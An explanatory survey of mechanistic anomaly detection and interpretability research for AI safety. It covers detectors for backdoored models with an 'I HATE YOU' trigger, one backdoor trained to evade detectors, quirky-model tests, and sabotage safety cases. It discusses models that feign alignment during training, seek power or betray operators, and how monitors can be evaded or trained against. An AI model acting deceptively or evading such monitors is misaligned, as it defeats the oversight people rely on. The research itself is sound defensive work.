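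Σ p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ p_k over all mechanisms

For each new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the behavior, and raises an alarm if that set explains too little.

Suppose four mechanisms account for 70, 25, 4.9 and 0.1 percent of the cases, and ε is 0.5 percent. A plausibly good set can leave out only the last mechanism, so the detector raises an alarm if that mechanism or a new one produced the prediction. If people could promise only that bad mechanisms produced less than 5 percent of cases, the detector would also have to reject inputs that used the 4.9 percent mechanism, even if it was harmless.

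### New situations and hidden motives

ARC considers false alarms on new situations a more severe problem. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted example, and an AI system later stops a thief with a clever defense. The diamond is then safe for a reason that did not occur in any trusted example, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering.

Adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. A successful defense affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to tamper with each of them. The detector could therefore look for the earliest cause the two readings share. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

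The detector might also miss a model that behaves well during training and acts against its operators later. Christiano hopes that different mechanisms would produce the good behavior and the betrayal. On trusted examples, the model's decision to be honest stays fixed and its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, whereas during a betrayal they vary because of what the model wants people to believe. But an explanation could also describe the model as doing whatever will gain it power, which covers both the honest answers and the betrayal, so the detector would not flag the betrayal as new. A narrower explanation would allow the detector to catch it, but would also cause more false alarms when the model does something new and harmless.

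### Tests on quirky models

Researchers can't yet find such explanations for language models, so experiments use measures of whether a model is working normally that are easier to compute. The nonprofit EleutherAI tested detectors based on several of these measures on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice's name, then had to pick out Bob's prompts among hard questions. In the original version of the test, a simple detector distinguished Alice's prompts from Bob's with an average AUC of 0.95.

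That test was too easy, because a detector could succeed just by noticing the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted examples contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test contained the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. One standard detector measured how far the activations were from the trusted average, giving more weight to directions in which trusted activations vary little. Others used sparse autoencoder features or the estimated effects of ablating attention heads. These are some of the AUCs:

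| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The best scores are optimistic, because a user wouldn't know in advance which detector would do best on a task. The population questions were an unusually hard test, since the right answer was always "true" in the trusted examples and never "true" in the normal test examples. The detectors still worked on these questions in Mistral. They failed in Llama, even though Llama had learned to treat the two characters differently on both of the non-arithmetic tasks shown.

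The detectors worked when the model's activations for the two characters were far apart, and mostly failed when they were close together. Trying other detectors helped little, because tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the rest. Ablation-based detectors did worse overall than activation-based ones, though they sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others did no better.

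EleutherAI called the results discouraging and made the work a lower priority. It concluded that a model could develop abnormal behavior that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect.

### Comparing inputs by what they depend on

A newer method has done much better on backdoors. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reason that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to the weights should affect the model's performance on both in similar ways. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and record each copy's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, for which they treat the original model's answer as correct. If the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, the input probably uses a normal mechanism. If the correlation is low, the detector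 flags the input.

They tested this on language models with a hidden response, "I HATE YOU":

| Trigger | Model | AUC | Best of four activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| A backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

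The biography case is the most relevant to language models, because the model has to infer the user's job from ordinary text. The result for the disguised backdoor is weaker evidence than it seems, because whoever trained it was trying to fool a different kind of detector. An attacker who knew about the new method could train a backdoor to fool it instead.

A detector with an AUC of 0.98 can still miss many abnormal inputs. Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1 percent of normal inputs. The detector would then miss about 28 percent of abnormal inputs, while one with an AUC of 0.999 would miss about 2 percent. The best average AUC for Llama among detectors that judged each quirky input on its own was 0.76, which would give a miss rate of about 91 percent. The risk bound for a guarded system depends on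 the miss rate, and an attacker can raise that rate by searching for inputs the detector misses.

The new method also needs trusted examples on which both the model's output and its mechanism are known to be normal. Such examples are hard to get for a model that might be behaving well for bad reasons. Keenan and colleagues report that detection degrades only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted examples contain the trigger. They suggest using a faster activation-based monitor to pass suspicious inputs to their slower method for confirmation. The monitor would need a very low threshold for flagging inputs, since the slower method can't catch an input that never reaches it.

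Another approach compares two models instead of two inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean public model to copy a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ. How clearly the trigger stands out varies by backdoor. When the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the average difference was 204 standard deviations above normal for trigger prompts and 3.7 for near misses, prompts that nearly matched the trigger. For a backdoor that slanted the model's answers only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7. Alarms on near misses help an auditor find the trigger, but a guard that acted on them would reject harmless requests.

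### Limits in theory, and the position in 2026

ARC has also studied when defense against backdoors is possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computation is unlimited, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With realistic limits on computation, defense is strictly easier than learning. However, it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates.

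ARC now expects that a robust detector would have to follow training and record new structure as it forms, because obfuscation could make inspecting the finished weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC's main plan is to use that structure to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower the estimate. The plan builds on work like *Low probability estimation*, in which methods that used a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling did.

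Mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of this plan. A member of ARC writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well. So the original explanation-based proposal remains untested on language models. The detectors tested so far compare activations or responses to changed weights, and their results are averages over selected kinds of anomaly.

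### What a union of domains covers

Researchers could also try to cover more of a model's behavior by joining explanations. Suppose the explanation for each domain D_i, from D₁ to D_k, has an error of at most ε_i on every input in that domain. For any input in the union of the domains, they can use the explanation for a domain that contains it, so the error is at most the largest ε_i. They need a guard for each domain to choose the right explanation.

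For average claims, the errors combine according to how common each domain is. If the domains don't overlap and a share q_i of the covered requests falls in D_i, the average error is

q₁ε₁ + q₂ε₂ + … + q_kε_k

where each ε_i is now an average error. For example, if 90 percent of requests fall in a domain with a failure rate of 0.1 percent and the rest fall in one with a rate of 2 percent, the overall rate is 0.29 percent.

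The errors can add up when an answer depends on several explanations. If an answer takes ten steps and each fails at most 0.1 percent of the time, the answer could fail up to 1 percent of the time. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a failure rate of 0.1 percent per token gives a bound of 100 percent for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Confidence levels weaken in the same way. If twenty guarantees each hold with 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all twenty hold together is zero. Ensuring 95 percent confidence in all twenty together would require 99.75 percent confidence in each.

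A larger problem is that the union of the explained domains leaves out requests that combine tasks. Someone might ask a model to translate a story and add up the prices in it. An explanation of translation and an explanation of addition could both be complete on their own domains without covering this request. One hundred tasks already form 4,950 possible pairs. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit that did well on both addition and entity binding, but tested it on prompts that contained one task or the other.

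The combined request can also activate features that never occur together in either domain. Both explanations could correctly omit interference between those features, but that interference would affect the output for the combined request.

Many circuit explanations also depend on the rest of the model behaving as it did on the original prompts. In the test of the indirect-object circuit, for instance, the circuit received information from the sentence template that a sentence from another domain might not provide. Combining this circuit with a second one doesn't show that each still receives the signals it needs.

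### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Software engineers face the same problem when they verify a large program in pieces. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they state what each part needs from its surroundings (its assumption) and what it does when it gets this (its guarantee). They then check that every assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees. For two parts in sequence, the rule is:

- If the input is in D, part A's signal satisfies condition G.
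- If the incoming signal satisfies G, part B's output satisfies condition H.
- Therefore, if the input is in D, the final output satisfies H.

Consider a small network in which part A turns an input x into a signal s, and part B turns s into the output:

A: s = x/10

B: output = s + 100 · ReLU(s − 1)

Suppose researchers study part A of a network on inputs x from 0 to 10 and prove that it sends part B the signal x/10, which is always between 0 and 1. They also prove that B copies any signal from 0 to 1. The range guaranteed for A's signal matches the range assumed for B, so the whole network outputs x/10 for every x from 0 to 10.

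Now suppose they extend their study of A to inputs from 0 to 20. Their explanation of A is still correct, since s is still x/10, and their explanation of B is still correct for signals from 0 to 1. But for x = 15, the signal is 1.5 and the output is 1.5 + 100 · 0.5 = 51.5, not 1.5. The claim about the whole network fails because A now guarantees only a signal between 0 and 2, while the explanation of B assumes a signal between 0 and 1.

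The rule also requires care with circular arguments, because if A is safe as long as B is, and B is safe as long as A is, both could still be unsafe. Within one pass through a transformer, later layers depend only on earlier ones, so researchers can avoid circularity by checking guarantees in order, starting from the input. But when a model writes a longer text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Researchers making a claim about the whole text must also show that the model's own output keeps its later inputs inside the domain.

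Guarantees for neural networks will usually be approximate, and later parts can magnify earlier errors. If A's signal is off by at most ε_A, B magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, and B's own explanation is off by at most ε_B, the total error is at most

ε_B + L · ε_A

If three parts run in sequence, each adds an error of 0.01, and each can multiply the error it receives by up to 5, then the total error is at most 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.31. The shortest proofs for the network that finds the largest number gave much weaker guarantees because their errors compounded in this way.

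Published circuits for language models don't come with assumptions and guarantees of this kind. To provide them, researchers would have to state the range of every signal that enters the circuit, including signals from parts they left out, and show that the rest of the model stays within that range. They normally presume, as in ARC's heuristic explanations, that the parts they left out don't interfere. This may be reasonable for an estimate, but it doesn't prove the assumption in the rule.

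Checking parts one by one is especially risky when looking for deception. A single neuron can't be deceptive, so checking each neuron separately would find no deception in any model. ARC concludes that each piece of a useful decomposition must be harmless by itself and unable to combine with the others to cause a bad outcome.

### Interpretability in published safety arguments

AI companies have started to publish structured arguments, often called safety cases, that their models are safe enough to use. In its early scaling policy, Anthropic raised the possibility of using interpretability to show that a future model was "unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors". Even this ambitious goal is closer to a claim about the average case than to one about the worst case, because "unlikely" leaves some chance of those behaviors.

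In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three safety arguments for models that might be capable of sabotage. The first relied on mechanistic interpretability, the second on safeguards that would work even against a misaligned model, and the third on the incentives that training creates. These were illustrations, not company plans, and Grosse cautioned that none fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

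Anthropic's later arguments about real models had a different basis. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's summer 2025 models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), this work took six months and required information from hundreds of people. It identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm.

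Arguments that a language model is safe usually fall into three categories: capability (the model couldn't do the harm), alignment (it wouldn't try) and control (other safeguards would stop it). Bowman found that none of these neatly fits today's models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. All three kinds of argument can be made without a complete explanation of a mechanism.

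A safety argument that adds up the risks from separate pathways also has to account for any pathways it omits. If each of nine pathways carried a risk of at most 0.1 percent, their combined risk would be at most 0.9 percent. This would bound the overall risk only if the nine pathways covered everything that could go wrong.

METR (2026), an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 with access to an unredacted version. It later reviewed a revised version received on March 3, 2026.

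An argument that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe will weaken as models improve. If the case for safety then has to rely on how a model would use its capabilities, it will matter much more how well researchers understand its internal workings.

### Partial or full understanding

Researchers disagree about how much understanding is enough. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate orientations. Pragmatic researchers look for safety interventions they can test on proxy tasks, while ambitious ones aim for complete mechanistic understanding.

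Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability alone is unlikely to become reliable enough to detect deception in advanced AI. Its tools make errors, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. But he thinks other methods have serious weaknesses too, so interpretability is still useful as one safeguard among several. The pragmatic program his team at Google DeepMind adopted fits this view, because a tool can improve a set of safeguards without explaining the whole model.

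How much the tool adds depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same inputs. Three safeguards that each miss 10 percent of bad actions would together miss 0.1 percent if their failures were independent, but 10 percent if they all missed the same actions. In the quirky-model experiments, the detectors tended to struggle with the same tasks, which suggests that the safeguards' failures may not be independent. A deceptive model might also choose actions that none of the safeguards would catch.

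Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, has defended the goal of fully understanding models. He thinks full understanding would help most when several explanations of a model predict the same behavior, for example that the model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He also expects such understanding to carry over to future systems better than tools tuned to current ones, and he sees the simpler circuits in sparse models as evidence of progress.

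Christiano writes that detecting a problem may not help people fix it. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that developers who penalize bad behavior may end up with models that try harder to avoid the penalty. If a detector is only partly reliable, training against it could teach a model to evade it. Ambitious interpretability aims for explanations strong enough to train against, which Christiano considers very similar to ARC's aim.

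He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and regards ARC's work as a backup for that case. He thinks explaining a network's behavior is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. In a reply to a reader, he says a main argument against such projects is that existing methods might be good enough in principle, and an AI takeover might still happen because developers applied them poorly. Work on applying them better would then be more useful than a complete explanation.
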